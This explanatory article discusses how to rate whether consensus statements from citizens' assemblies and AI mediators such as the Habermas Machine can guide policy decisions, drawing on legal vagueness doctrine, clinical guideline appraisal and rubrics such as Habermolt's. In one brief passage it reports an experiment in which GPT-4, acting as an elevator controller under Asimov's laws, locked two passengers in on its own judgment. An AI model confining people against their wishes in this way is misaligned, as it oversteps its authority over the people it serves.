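# Testing whether a group's consensus statement can guide decisions: action-guidingness ratings and decision-derivation tests

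## Group statements and the gap between agreeing and deciding

A group statement is a short text that expresses a position a group shares. Examples include the recommendations of a citizens' assembly, a party platform, and the agreed text at the end of a negotiation. The wording has to be acceptable to people with different views. The members can draft it themselves or leave it to a mediator, and in recent years researchers have also given the job to large language models, programs that learn to read and write prose from very large amounts of text.

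Language models are attractive for drafting group statements mostly because of scale. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of older methods: focus groups are too small to represent a population, polls allow only a handful of judgments and no discussion, and citizens' assemblies take a lot of participants' time. Online platforms such as Pol.is let large numbers of people vote on one another's short comments and show how opinions cluster, but they handle the reasoning in those comments poorly. A language model can read all the contributions and draft a joint position within seconds.

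The obvious way to judge a group's draft statement is by endorsement, meaning how far the group's members say they agree with it or prefer it to others. But members can strongly endorse a statement that leaves the official who receives it with no idea what to do. Such a statement lacks action-guidingness, the degree to which accepting a statement settles which concrete options to take and which to reject.

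### How the Habermas Machine produces a statement

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people reach understanding through argument. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 participants.

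A session starts from a yes-or-no question about public policy, for instance whether to lower the voting age to 16. The groups have at most five members, who never speak to one another. Each member privately writes a short opinion with reasons, and the procedure then runs in five steps:

1. A first language model, the generative model, reads all the opinions and writes a batch of candidate statements, each of which combines the opinions in a different way.
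2. A second model, the reward model, predicts from each member's opinion how much that member would agree with each candidate. The system turns these predictions into one ranking per member, holds a simulated election and keeps the winner.
3. The members read several statements produced in this way and rank them. Their votes pick the initial group statement.
4. Each member writes a critique of that statement. The system takes in the critiques together with the original opinions and the first winner, and produces revised statements, which the members rank again.
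5. The members choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

One question takes about fifteen minutes.

Voting therefore happens at two levels, first among predicted members and then among real ones. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), which analyzes such systems using voting theory, reports that the generative model samples sixteen candidates for each simulated election and that the members themselves rank four of the winners. Both elections use the Schulze method, which counts ranked ballots by comparing candidates in pairs. A candidate that a majority prefers to each of the others always wins. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials, the researchers chose this method partly because near-copies of a candidate do not distort the result. This matters when one model writes all the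 candidates and many of them are similar.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and found that the simulated election, which predicts and counts members' votes, was most responsible for statements that groups endorsed highly. Both models had also been trained on earlier participants' judgments. The reward model learned from their rankings, and the generative model learned from statements they had scored above 5 on average on a seven-point quality scale. So training, the simulated election and the real vote all favour texts that people like. However, Palomo Hernández (2025) notes in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that members judge the quality of the argument as well as their agreement with it, so a member who finds a statement empty can mark it down for that.

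### What the study measured

The main result is that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. They also rated the machine's statements as more informative, clearer and less biased. According to the LessWrong explainer, the mediators had no training and came from the same pool as the participants.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also measured whether participants changed their views, by asking how far they agreed with a position (such as "Voting should be compulsory") before and after the session. Many had shifted, and views within groups had moved closer together, which did not happen among people who only read one another's opinions. Human mediators did about as well as the machine on this measure. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), a report of a talk by two of the researchers, adds that the shifts were small and that views on deeply entrenched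 issues hardly changed. The researchers also compared the texts numerically and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. They then repeated the exercise in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members matched the demographic make-up of the United Kingdom, with similar results.

None of these measures tests whether a reader could use the statement to decide what a government should do next. Preference measures compare one text with another. Ratings of clarity and informativeness come closer, but a clear statement can leave every practical choice open, and a statement can inform readers about the group's reasons without pointing to a decision. The position question concerns policy, but it is the question the group began with, and it records what the members think, which may differ from what an outsider could infer from their statement.

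In one of the published sessions, a group of five discussed compulsory voting, and the winning statement came down mainly against it. The statement also contained a compromise that none of the members had proposed: the government should invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. By the end, four of the five held that the government should not fine people who fail to vote. A minister who accepted the statement could rule out a bill to introduce fines, but would still have to decide which non-coercive measures to fund and how much to spend. The study asked yes-or-no questions, so a machine-written statement that takes a side settles at least the question asked, but it can leave the decisions that follow open.

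Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe common ground as a precursor to negotiation or decision. They say the system should supply proposals for people to discuss and should not produce binding policy on its own. According to The GovLab, how it might fit into formal policymaking is still debated. Yet the same researchers open their paper with the hope that public deliberation could give timely guidance on a range of issues, and they discuss what the system would need before it could inform real policy. A group statement has to contain some guidance if it is to inform policy.

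Critics have mostly questioned whether groups should aim for agreement in the first place. Palomo Hernández argues that the design overrates agreement as a goal and reduces the members to people who write opinions and score texts. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from Volpe, who reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discourse and never as its purpose. These objections leave open whether the agreed text can settle a decision.

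### Two invented statements on the minimum wage

In a made-up example, a group has discussed whether to raise its country's minimum wage, which is half of median earnings. It is considering two statements, labelled V for "vague" and S for "specific".

- V: "Wages should be fair to workers and affordable for employers."
- S: "Parliament should raise the minimum wage to two-thirds of median earnings by 2029 and exempt firms with under ten staff for two years."

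Suppose that the government now faces three follow-up decisions, which nobody put to the group while it was working on its statement:

1. What level should the minimum wage reach, as a share of median earnings?
2. Should the smallest firms have a permanent exemption?
3. Should workers under 21 have a lower rate?

V settles none of them. An official who thinks a fair wage must cover the rent can quote V to support a wage well above half of median earnings, while a colleague who thinks employers such as cafés and care homes cannot afford more can quote it to support leaving the wage where it is. A permanent exemption would make the wage affordable for small employers but is arguably unfair to their workers, and a lower rate for the young raises the same conflict between fairness and affordability. V may rule out extreme options that no one in the government was proposing, such as a wage that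 would close most of the country's businesses.

S settles the first two. The level is two-thirds of median earnings, with a date attached. The exemption lasts two years, so a permanent one is out, and a reader needs no opinion of her own about small firms to see it. On the third decision S offers no help. "The minimum wage" could mean a single rate for everybody or the main adult rate with a lower one beneath it, and both readings fit the text. Other things stay open as well, such as whether two part-timers count as one member of staff. A statement can guide some decisions and not others, and for that reason it makes sense to speak of degrees. (The exact criteria are the matter of "What counts as guiding action".)

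S is not necessarily the better statement. Two-thirds might be a bad level. S might also misrepresent the group, if one forceful member supplied the number and the others let it pass. A statement can guide decisions without faithfully representing the group, so a test of guidance can miss this problem.

A statement similar to V appears in *Agora* (2026), a paper about a tool that teaches people to find consensus with the help of AI personas. Its rubric for scoring consensus statements separates quality from popular support. The rubric's example of an ambiguous statement is "the wage should be fair", which may have high support and a low quality score. A complex proposal with tangible mechanisms may have low support and a high quality score. The example is a scoring instruction rather than a measured result, but it shows that the designers of such tools expect support and quality to differ.

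On this view, selecting statements for endorsement could favour V. Each definite term gives some member a reason to rank a statement lower, whereas everyone can interpret "fair" and "affordable" as they like. Suppose five members must choose between V and S. Two want exactly what S contains and rank it first. Two more would welcome the exemption but find the level too high, and the fifth likes the level but objects to any exemption. Those three rank V first, so V wins by three votes to two, although three of the five support the level in S and four support the exemption. If one of the three had minded vagueness more than the term he disliked, S would have won. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) reason the same way in *Habermolt*, a study of a platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. They note that a statement which names an actor, a mechanism or a deadline takes a position some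 will not endorse. Tessler, Evans and colleagues fear that optimising for endorsement in very large groups might yield "short, bland statements", though the statements in their small groups were informative. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, suggest that ambiguity may help people agree on a policy by postponing their dispute until someone has to apply it. This hypothesis still needs testing, and the first evidence is divided. The comparison by Low and colleagues shows a trade-off, but the data of Dong and colleagues show no such relationship (see "Whether statements that guide action lose endorsement").

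To test it, or to find out whether a given statement is more like V or S, we need a measure of guidance that does not depend on endorsement. An action-guidingness rating is a person's or language model's score for how well a decision-maker could derive concrete choices from a statement. Low and colleagues, for example, want a statement that a policymaker could draft from. An application test gives several readers the same statement and the same concrete cases and checks whether they reach the same verdicts, much as Dong and colleagues do when they ask whether a policy permits or prohibits each of a set of cases. A prediction test has readers answer follow-up questions, such as the three above, from the statement alone and compares their answers with the group members' own.

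## What counts as guiding action

At a minimum, a statement guides a decision-maker if accepting it rules out at least one of her options. The option must be real, so the ruinous wage that V excludes does not count. S passes, because a minister who accepts it can no longer leave the wage at half of median earnings or raise it to only 60 percent.

A reader can derive an instruction from a statement and still not know what to do. In *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*, the philosopher Holly Smith (2012) discusses a puzzle that Eugene Bales raised about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most utility (roughly, well-being). Someone with no idea of the consequences of her choices can still derive the instruction "Perform the act that would maximize utility", but she can't tell which act that is because she lacks what Bales calls an "immediately helpful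 description" of it. An official can likewise derive from V the instruction to set whichever wage is fair and affordable. To guide her, a statement has to rule out options under the descriptions she works with, such as "60 percent of median earnings" or "no exemption".

A statement can pass this minimal test and still leave a lot to guesswork. A usable instruction may need up to five parts:

| Part | V | S |
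|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Nobody in particular | Parliament |
| What they do | No action, only a quality that wages should have | Raise the minimum wage and exempt some firms |
| Under which conditions | None | The exemption is for firms with under ten staff |
| How much, or by when | "Fair" and "affordable" | Two-thirds of median earnings by 2029; two years for the exemption |
| What gives way in a conflict | No ranking of fairness and affordability | Workers in small firms wait two years; nothing on a recession |

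Not every statement needs all five. "There should be no lower rate for workers under 21" works without a deadline. A statement can also omit the actor when only one body has the power to act.

Drafters easily forget the last part, because its absence does no harm until something goes wrong. If unemployment doubles in 2028, Parliament cannot tell from S whether the 2029 target still stands. An order of precedence can help with such conflicts, but only up to a point. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots include one, under which a robot must obey orders unless obeying would conflict with the law against harming humans. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 was given these laws and played the controller of an elevator during a deadly epidemic. Two passengers who seemed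 unaware of the lockdown insisted on going to the lobby. The model locked them in to keep them safe, then later released them on the grounds that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good. The ranking of the laws did not help, because letting the passengers out and keeping them in could both count as harm.

### Executability and decidability

Doctors have a similar problem with clinical guidelines, in which medical societies recommend how to manage a condition. In *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)*, Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues (2005) present a checklist for finding recommendations that will be hard to carry out. They single out two of its ten dimensions as critical: executability (whether it is clear what to do) and decidability (whether it is clear when to do it). Before judging these, users rewrite each recommendation as conditions and actions, roughly in the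 form "if the patient has these signs, do this". ("How raters score a statement" describes the rating procedure.)

The researchers tried the checklist on a draft guideline for otitis media with effusion, a childhood condition in which fluid collects behind the eardrum. The draft recommended that clinicians document a detailed set of physical findings during the child's "initial assessment". It was unclear when to do this, because a child under continuous care sees doctors repeatedly, and they might disagree about which visit was the initial one. A later passage in the draft also called for the same findings at every medical encounter. The published guideline uses "each assessment" instead, so doctors no longer have to decide which visit counts, but they have to document more than a single early record. To make the recommendation decidable, the committee had to choose between the two policies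 in its draft.

S is executable, since a civil servant could start on the bill tomorrow. It is weaker on decidability, because an inspector can't always tell whether a firm with part-timers is small enough for the exemption. The group could fix this in much the same way the doctors did, for example by writing "fewer than ten employees, full-time or part-time". V has neither a condition nor an action to check. Decidability matters most for the parts of a statement that people will apply repeatedly, such as the exemption. It matters less for the wage increase, because Parliament raises the wage once and a date is enough to settle when.

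### What action-guidingness is not

Readers can easily mistake clarity or length for action-guidingness. "Half of us want a higher minimum wage and half do not" is clear, but a minister who accepts it has as many options as before. "Abolish the minimum wage" settles all three follow-up decisions in four words, while V would settle none of them even with ten pages on the dignity of work attached.

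Concrete wording can also be a misleading sign that a statement guides action. Researchers have collected ratings of about 40,000 English words on a scale from abstract to concrete, and Dong and colleagues compare their measure of ambiguity with one based on such scores. "A cleaner should be able to put bread on the table" refers to tangible things but leaves the wage as open as V does. "Index the minimum wage to median earnings" consists almost entirely of abstract terms, but an official could work out next year's rate from it.

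Strictness alone doesn't make a statement guide action either. "Employers must never pay an exploitative wage" allows no exceptions, but two employers can disagree completely about what it forbids. In *How to Do Things with Standards*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2015) cites Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman and degrading treatment without exception, but in general terms that require value judgments. S, by contrast, is precise, though it is only a recommendation.

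Finally, a statement can guide action and still be wrong. An instruction to take half a litre of blood from every pneumonia patient on the day of admission is executable and decidable, but it is terrible medicine. Shiffman and colleagues therefore distinguish a recommendation's implementability from its scientific validity.

### When clear principles conflict

The examples so far have been single sentences, but many group statements are lists. Each item on a list can be clear enough to act on even when the whole list is not. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project produced a list of this kind in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for a language model's behaviour, submitting over 1,100 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes. The organisers kept the statements that reached a threshold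 of consensus within the opinion groups they had identified, and rewrote them as instructions for training a model.

He and colleagues find that some principles are too vague to follow even on their own, such as the instruction to choose the "most worthwhile" response, and that others conflict with each other. For example, participants proposed that AI should accept people of every race, age, religion and sexual orientation, but also that developers should keep DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) out of its training. The developers filtered out conflicts of this sort. These two principles don't strictly contradict each other, since one is about the model's behavior and the other about its training, and a developer might claim to satisfy both.

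Among the principles that remained, He and colleagues found a better example. The instruction to be "as helpful to the user as possible" often conflicts with the rules on safety. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals give off poisonous gas when mixed. Under the first principle the model should answer fully, but under a rule against helping people do harm it should perhaps refuse. A reader would know what to do with either principle alone, but given both and no ranking, she has to decide for herself which matters more.

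Courts have rules for handling such conflicts. In the United States, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and under one canon of interpretation, judges give effect to neither of two provisions that became law together and truly contradict each other. Group statements rarely come with such rules. A rater who scores the sentences one at a time will miss conflicts between them, and adding a clear sentence can make the whole statement less useful if it conflicts with another.

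### Usable by whom?

Whether a statement guides action also depends on what the reader knows. A minister without earnings statistics cannot convert "two-thirds of the median" into an hourly rate. We could call that a defect of S, or say that S settles the matter in principle and she only lacks the median figure.

Moral philosophers disagree about the same point. Some of them hold that a moral principle is unacceptable if people cannot use it to make decisions. James Hudson rejected one form of utilitarianism on this ground, because nobody can be confident which act will maximize utility over the very long run. Smith set out to define what "use" means here. Take a principle that prescribes acts with a certain feature. On her account, somewhat simplified, an agent can use it in the narrow sense if:

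- there is a particular act that she believes she can perform, in the sense of knowing how to go about it;
- she believes that this act has the feature;
- these beliefs would lead her to derive a prescription for that act, if she wanted to derive one from the principle.

She can use it in the broad sense if, in addition, the beliefs are true.

Smith's examples concern employees whose principle is to carry out their job responsibilities, which include opening a safe. Sally knows this and knows how to open it, so she can use the principle in both senses. Polly believes the same things but has the wrong combination. She can use the principle only in the narrow sense, because what she decides to do won't work. Molly has no idea what her responsibilities are. She can tell herself to carry them out, but she cannot get started, and Smith holds that she cannot use the principle at all. An inspector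 who exempts a firm that now has twelve employees because an old staff list shows eight is in Polly's position with respect to S.

The official with V seems to be in Molly's position, except that she can get a figure out of V if she is already convinced that a fair wage must cover the rent. Her colleague who worries about cafés gets a different figure. Smith's discussion of vague principles suggests what has gone wrong. A principle against killing "persons" that leaves open whether fetuses are persons is no use by itself for deciding about abortion. A reader with firm views on fetuses can reach a verdict, but only by relying on those views. A definition for group statements therefore has to limit what readers may add.

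Peter Graham (2019), reviewing Smith's later book *Making Morality Work*, objects that her definition asks for too much certainty because it requires full belief. An employee who is only fairly confident that opening the safe is her job cannot use the principle, and Smith accepts this consequence. Her remedy is to supplement a moral theory with a ranked series of fallback guides, such as "Do what will maximize expected value" or, more modestly, doing what one's predecessor in office did in similar circumstances. Graham thinks the definition itself is wrong. Suppose that pressing a button has a 50 percent chance of producing more utility than doing nothing, and otherwise has no effect. Graham argues that someone who wants to maximize utility should obviously press it, and that in doing so she uses the principle of maximizing utility, although she doesn't know that pressing will help. He would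 also drop the requirement that a moral theory be usable, because he thinks some people may be unable to use a true theory in some situations through a deficiency of their own.

Whatever the answer for moral theories, a group statement is meant to help a particular recipient decide. "Set the wage at the level that will have reduced poverty most by 2050" may have a correct answer, but no minister can find it, so the statement doesn't help her choose. The test is therefore what this decision-maker can derive with the information she has. Graham's button is still a good reason not to demand certainty. Ministers work from forecasts, and a minister with a decent forecast can use a statement that calls for the highest wage that causes no job losses.

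In *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, Clarke-Doane (2021) raises the more radical objection that a person may know everything she ought to do and still face the question of what to do. A minister can likewise understand S completely and not act on it. Action-guidingness therefore concerns what follows once she accepts the statement, which is a separate question from whether she should accept it.

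### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers would mostly call S a rule and V a standard. As Waldron explains the terms, a rule uses relatively precise, descriptive language, as a speed limit does, while a standard uses evaluative or otherwise vague language, as in the duty to drive with reasonable care. The US Constitution contains both: a president must be at least thirty-five years old, and bail must not be "excessive". People who write a rule make all the relevant value judgments themselves, whereas people who write a standard leave some of them to whoever applies it. This makes standards hard to predict in a society with many moral outlooks, because nobody can be sure what an official will find excessive. Rules have a different drawback, which is that they draw arbitrary lines, such as the age of thirty-five or the ten members of staff in S.

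American courts have had to decide when a law is too vague to guide anyone. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, they strike down criminal laws that fail either of two requirements. *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that ordinary people must be able to understand what the law forbids, and that the law must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court regards the second requirement as more important. Courts have struck down a ban on loitering, defined as remaining "in any one place with no apparent purpose", and a ban on gathering on sidewalks and annoying passers-by.

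Montana tried a standard and a rule on the same roads. In 1998 the daytime speed limit on the state's highways was a standard with no number in it. The statute, *Speed restrictions* in the Montana Code Annotated (1997), required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", taking into account factors that included traffic, brakes, the width of the road and the view ahead. The Montana Supreme Court (1998) declared this requirement void for vagueness. The driver, Stanko, had been doing 85 miles per hour in a car in excellent condition, on a dry and nearly empty rural road in clear daylight, and the court held that the statute did not clearly prohibit this. The judges split four to three, as the Deseret News reported in *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998). The state then adopted a limit of 75 on interstate highways, according to *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*,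 a later Deseret News article. The list of factors is interesting for anyone drafting a group statement because it gave drivers things to consider but no way to get from them to a speed.

Under this doctrine, judges do not void a law merely because marginal cases are hard, and they accept more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on noise or diversions that disturb a school, although nobody had specified a volume. But the Congressional Research Service notes that in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Court denied that a vague provision is constitutional just because some conduct clearly falls under it. Similarly, V clearly excludes a ruinous wage but does not help with the choices the government faces. A group statement should not have to meet the standard of a criminal law, because people are not imprisoned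 for misreading it. The doctrine's two requirements still suggest two questions to ask about it: whether a reader can reach a verdict, and whether different readers would reach the same one.

Waldron thinks lawyers undervalue standards. In *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* (2011), he discusses a "reasonable speed" statute that came before an Ohio court in 1917. Under the statute, a driver has to look at the conditions and work out a suitable speed. Waldron counts this as guidance because the law directs her reasoning towards a particular question and treats her as able to answer it. He qualifies this in *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* (2016), where he argues that evaluative terms work best when there is good reason to expect citizens and officials to apply them alike. "Reasonable and proper" could be enough in a village where everyone drives at much the same speed. V has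 no such agreement behind it. The group met to discuss the minimum wage because people disagree about what is fair and affordable.

Leaving discretion is also practical because drafters cannot foresee everything, and He and colleagues grant that open wording lets a law adapt to changing circumstances. A group can leave a minister room and still guide her in at least three ways. It can set an aim: "By 2035 nobody who works full-time should earn less than the poverty line." She chooses the means, but she cannot choose a plan that would leave full-time workers below the line. It can set a priority, such as "Where a higher wage would cost jobs, protect the jobs", which helps with the recession that S does not cover. Or it can prohibit something, as the ban on a lower rate for the young does, which answers the third follow-up decision and leaves everything else open.

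None of these needs to be vague. In *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, Lanius uses a distinction between vagueness and generality that many defenders of vagueness overlook. "At least 60 percent of median earnings" is general because it permits many levels, but a reader can tell whether any given level is permitted. With "a decent level", which is vague, she cannot always tell. Lanius still believes that vagueness has a function in law, but a group that only wants to leave the minister some choice can often do so with a general statement instead of a vague one.

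### A working definition

A statement guides a decision-maker to the degree that accepting it settles which options to take and which to reject. This degree can vary with the decision-maker, the set of options and the background knowledge.

The decision-maker matters because people have different powers. For Parliament, S is an instruction to legislate, while a café owner can only plan for a higher wage bill. The background knowledge includes facts the decision-maker has or can look up, reasonable forecasts, and the usual meanings of legal terms. It excludes her own opinion on the question that divided the group, since otherwise V would count as guidance for anyone with strong views on wages.

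A statement can also fail to cover an option. Dong and colleagues, who also define ambiguity relative to chosen cases and readers, give the example of a school policy that students cannot use AI for their homework. A student who uses AI to quiz herself does not break the policy, but the policy does not clearly permit it either. Such an option counts as unsettled, even if every reader agrees that the text does not cover it.

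The result depends on which decisions are tested as much as on how the statement is worded. S settles two of the three follow-up decisions about the minimum wage. If an examiner adds the questions of how to count part-timers and what to do in a recession, S settles two of five, even though its wording is the same. A score for action-guidingness therefore means little without the list of decisions used, and someone who has already read the statement can easily write a list that gives it a high score.

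## How raters score a statement

To score V for action-guidingness, a rater reads one sentence and rates how well a minister could use it to make a decision. The score also depends on who the raters are, what they see, which question they answer and what each point on the scale means.

### The raters and what they read

Raters can score a statement as a whole or one recommendation at a time. Low and colleagues score whole statements, which are only one to three sentences long on their platform, Habermolt. Clinical guidelines are much longer, and one guideline can contain both easy and difficult recommendations, so Shiffman and colleagues apply most of the GLIA, their checklist for guidelines, to single recommendations. This could be worth doing for S as well, because its one sentence contains two recommendations, the increase and the exemption. A rater who scores them separately is more likely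 to notice that the exemption is less clear than the increase. Raters who score only the parts might miss a conflict between them, so the GLIA also has seven items about the guideline as a whole, including one on whether it is consistent with itself.

Low and colleagues use two LLM judges instead of human raters. These are language models prompted to act as raters, one made by OpenAI and the other by Anthropic, and neither wrote any of the statements. The researchers had started with only the OpenAI judge and with statements written by OpenAI and Google models. When that judge compared pairs of statements for how well they represented the participants, its results varied noticeably depending on which model had written which statement. In *Agora*, two human coders first scored 12 statements independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions, repeating these steps until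 their scores converged. The LLM judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the full set.

Other designs rely on people throughout. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,500 Americans to rate 750 summaries of public opinion written by language models, with six raters for each summary. Their dataset is called DeliberationBank. The GLIA needs a smaller team that includes both experts in putting guidelines into practice and experts in the clinical field. One person may need several hours to rate a guideline with 15 recommendations, and the team needs more time to settle its differences.

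None of these designs uses practising policymakers as raters. *Improving the adaptability of WHO evidence-informed guidelines for nutrition actions* (Dedios, Esperato and colleagues, 2017) comes closest. Outside experts, about half of whom specialised in implementation, applied an electronic version of the GLIA to World Health Organization nutrition guidelines. The choice of raters could matter for statements such as S. Someone who has drafted wage regulations would see at once that "staff" needs a definition, but a member of the public might miss this, as might a language model that has to imagine a civil servant.

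Raters may also see more than the statement. A rater who has read the opinions behind it can fill gaps that a minister, who usually receives the statement without them, cannot. In DeliberationBank, each rater writes down her own opinion on the question before reading the summary, which helps her judge whether the summary represents her. This would be a drawback when rating action-guidingness, because the rater must not add her own opinion on the disputed question to the text.

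### The wording of the question

Zhu and colleagues ask raters to score each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: how well it represents their perspective, how informative it is, how neutral it is, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it to make decisions. Zhu and colleagues call the last dimension policy approval, and it comes closest to measuring usefulness for policy. Informativeness is next, since a summary needs a lot of detail to get the top score.

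Neither measures action-guidingness. A rater may well approve of a summary which reports that the public is evenly split over the minimum wage, because policymakers ought to know this, even though it doesn't settle what the minimum wage should be. She may also disapprove of a statement that clearly recommends a policy because she dislikes the policy.

It is better to ask about the decision itself, such as whether a minister could set the level of the minimum wage from this statement alone. But this question also has two meanings. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, point out the same problem in law. A judge who calls a statute ambiguous may mean that she is unsure what it says or that ordinary readers would disagree about it. The researchers developed a survey to study such judgments and conclude that the distinction matters a great deal in practice.

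The distinction could affect a rater with a stake in the answer. A trade unionist rating V, for example, may be quite sure herself what the minister should do, because to her a fair wage is obviously a higher one. If she is asked instead whether most readers would arrive at the same wage, she has to consider how a café owner would read the sentence. The second wording should therefore make her less likely to score the statement by her own politics, but it requires her to guess how other people would read the text, and she may guess badly. An application test avoids the guessing by asking those people.

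Raters also need to agree on what they are judging. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that experts in mental health or law use to write rules for a language model's behaviour. In earlier workshops, mental health experts had spent much of their time on the wording of labels. The software therefore puts a short list of criteria at the top of the shared document, such as whether the rules draw on real practice in the field, and the group goes through it before drafting. Each time the group saves its text, a language model flags the criteria that the text seems to miss. The experts can overrule these flags, which are only meant to start a discussion. A panel that rates group statements could likewise agree, before scoring, on what a minister should be able to do with the text.

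### The five levels of the Habermolt rubric

Low and colleagues built an anchored rubric for what they call actionability, in which each level has a description and most levels also have an example from AI policy. A "model card" is a document a company publishes about one of its models.

| Level | What the statement contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pure principle | A value or a goal, with no mechanism, actor or commitment | Ethical AI must be a priority |
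| 2. Direction without specifics | A kind of action, but not who takes it, what counts as compliance or how anyone enforces it | AI systems should be transparent and accountable |
| 3. Recipe with a missing ingredient | One definite kind of action, with one or more institutions or mechanisms to carry it out, but no detail on some important point, such as the timeline, scope, threshold or enforcement | AI providers should publish model cards about their training data |
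| 4. Implementation-ready commitment | Who must act and what they must do, with one or more binding parameters, such as a deadline | AI providers must publish model cards within 30 days of a release, and an independent body must audit the cards every year |
| 5. Drafted policy | Text that reads like part of a statute, with named bodies, dates, limits of scope and remedies | No example |

The judge must pick the highest level that the statement fully satisfies. Level 4 also requires that a mid-level civil servant could draft a regulation from the statement without interpreting it further.

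V gets a 1. It names two values, fairness and affordability, but no action. A rater who relies more on the examples than the descriptions might give it a 2, because "wages should be fair and affordable" has the same form as the level 2 example about AI systems. But transparency, the value in that example, suggests disclosing information, while fairness in wages could call for an increase, a cut or no change.

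S gets a 4. It has an actor (Parliament), an action (raising the minimum wage) and several binding parameters, including the level, the date and the size of firm. It does not mention enforcement, but a country that already has a minimum wage also has some way of enforcing it. The civil servant's test is harder to pass because she would still have to decide how to count part-timers, and a strict rater could give S a 3 for that reason. But the level 4 example has similar gaps. It does not say which companies count as AI providers or what the audit should check, so S also qualifies for a 4. S falls short of level 5 because it is not written like a statute and contains no remedies.

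The descriptions and examples affect the scores. Low and colleagues left them out of an earlier version of the prompt, and the Anthropic judge gave 95 percent of the statements a 2, so its scores barely distinguished one statement from another. With the descriptions and examples included, the same judge's averages for the study's ten methods ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The OpenAI judge ranked the methods in the same order with both versions, so a vague scale does not affect every rater equally.

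A more serious problem is that the rubric gives credit for the parts of a usable instruction even if they settle nothing the minister has to decide. An invented example is "The wages commission must publish a report on fair pay by 1 March each year, and an independent body must audit it." This statement has an actor, an action and a deadline, so it gets a 4, the same as S, although it settles none of the three follow-up decisions about the minimum wage. "Abolish the minimum wage" settles all three, but it gets a 3 at best because it lacks an actor and a date. Raters could avoid such results if the rubric listed the decisions in question.

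### Other scales

*Agora* has a shorter scale for specificity, adapted from political scientist Rachel VanSickle-Ward's scheme for coding statutes. A statement gets 0 if anyone could agree with it, 1 if it gives only a direction ("Minimum wage should be raised"), 2 if it contains one concrete parameter ("Raise the minimum wage to $15") and 3 if it contains several. To decide between a 2 and a 3, the judge checks whether the statement covers how the policy would be carried out, such as who pays, who enforces it or when it phases in.

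V clearly gets a 0 on this scale, because one of the examples for 0 is that hiring should be fair to everyone. S gets a 3, the top score, because it includes a date and an exemption. The scale does not require a statement to name an actor, so it suits cases in which everybody knows who has the power to act. Its top score also requires less than the Habermolt rubric's, so S and a finished bill would both get a 3. This may not matter much for group statements, since few of them read like legislation. In the study by Low and colleagues, nine of the ten methods averaged 2.3 or less with either judge, so the top of their scale was little used.

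A separate prompt in *Agora* has a language model score "Specificity & Actionability" from 0 to 100, according to how concrete and testable a statement's positions are. The scale looks more precise than it is, because the prompt doesn't describe what any particular score means. If one judge gives S a 70 and another gives it an 80, there is no basis for deciding which is right. Raters who disagree about whether S deserves a 3 or a 4 on the Habermolt rubric at least have a specific issue to discuss, which is part-timers.

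*Agora* uses one model to score quality and another, GPT-4.1, to estimate popular support. GPT-4.1 reads interviews with 90 people and predicts how far each would agree with the policy. Using separate raters is important for any rating of action-guidingness. A rater who judged usefulness and popularity together might score a statement as more useful because it seemed popular, which would make the two measures look more correlated than they are.

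The GLIA has no levels at all. It consists of 31 items in ten dimensions: the seven on the guideline as a whole, 20 that raters apply to each recommendation, and four optional ones on how easily a computer system could carry out the recommendation. Besides executability and decidability, the dimensions cover matters such as whether the recommendation leaves room for judgment and whether it demands unfamiliar behaviour. Raters have four possible answers:

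- yes, if the recommendation fully meets the criterion;
- no, if it does not;
- a question mark, if the rater doesn't know enough to say;
- not applicable.

Unlike the Habermolt rubric, the GLIA has a useful question mark option. Under the Habermolt rubric, a rater who doesn't know whether employment law defines "staff" must still choose between a 3 and a 4 for S, and her guess then looks like a judgment about the text. With the GLIA, she would enter a question mark, and the team would find an expert to resolve it. For every "no", the team also writes down what is wrong and can suggest a remedy, which helps a group improve its statement more than a number would.

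### Combining the scores

Shiffman and colleagues tried combining raters' answers into a simple numeric score for an early version of the GLIA, but gave it up because the items were not equally important. A recommendation that failed only one of the 20 items would score 95 percent, even if it failed the item on whether a doctor can tell what to do.

*Agora* does compute a total, from specificity (0 to 3), justification (0 to 2) and acknowledgment of other perspectives (0 or 1). Validity is 1 for a serious policy statement and 0 for nonsense, so nonsense always scores zero:

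quality = validity × (specificity/3 + justification/2 + acknowledgment) / 3

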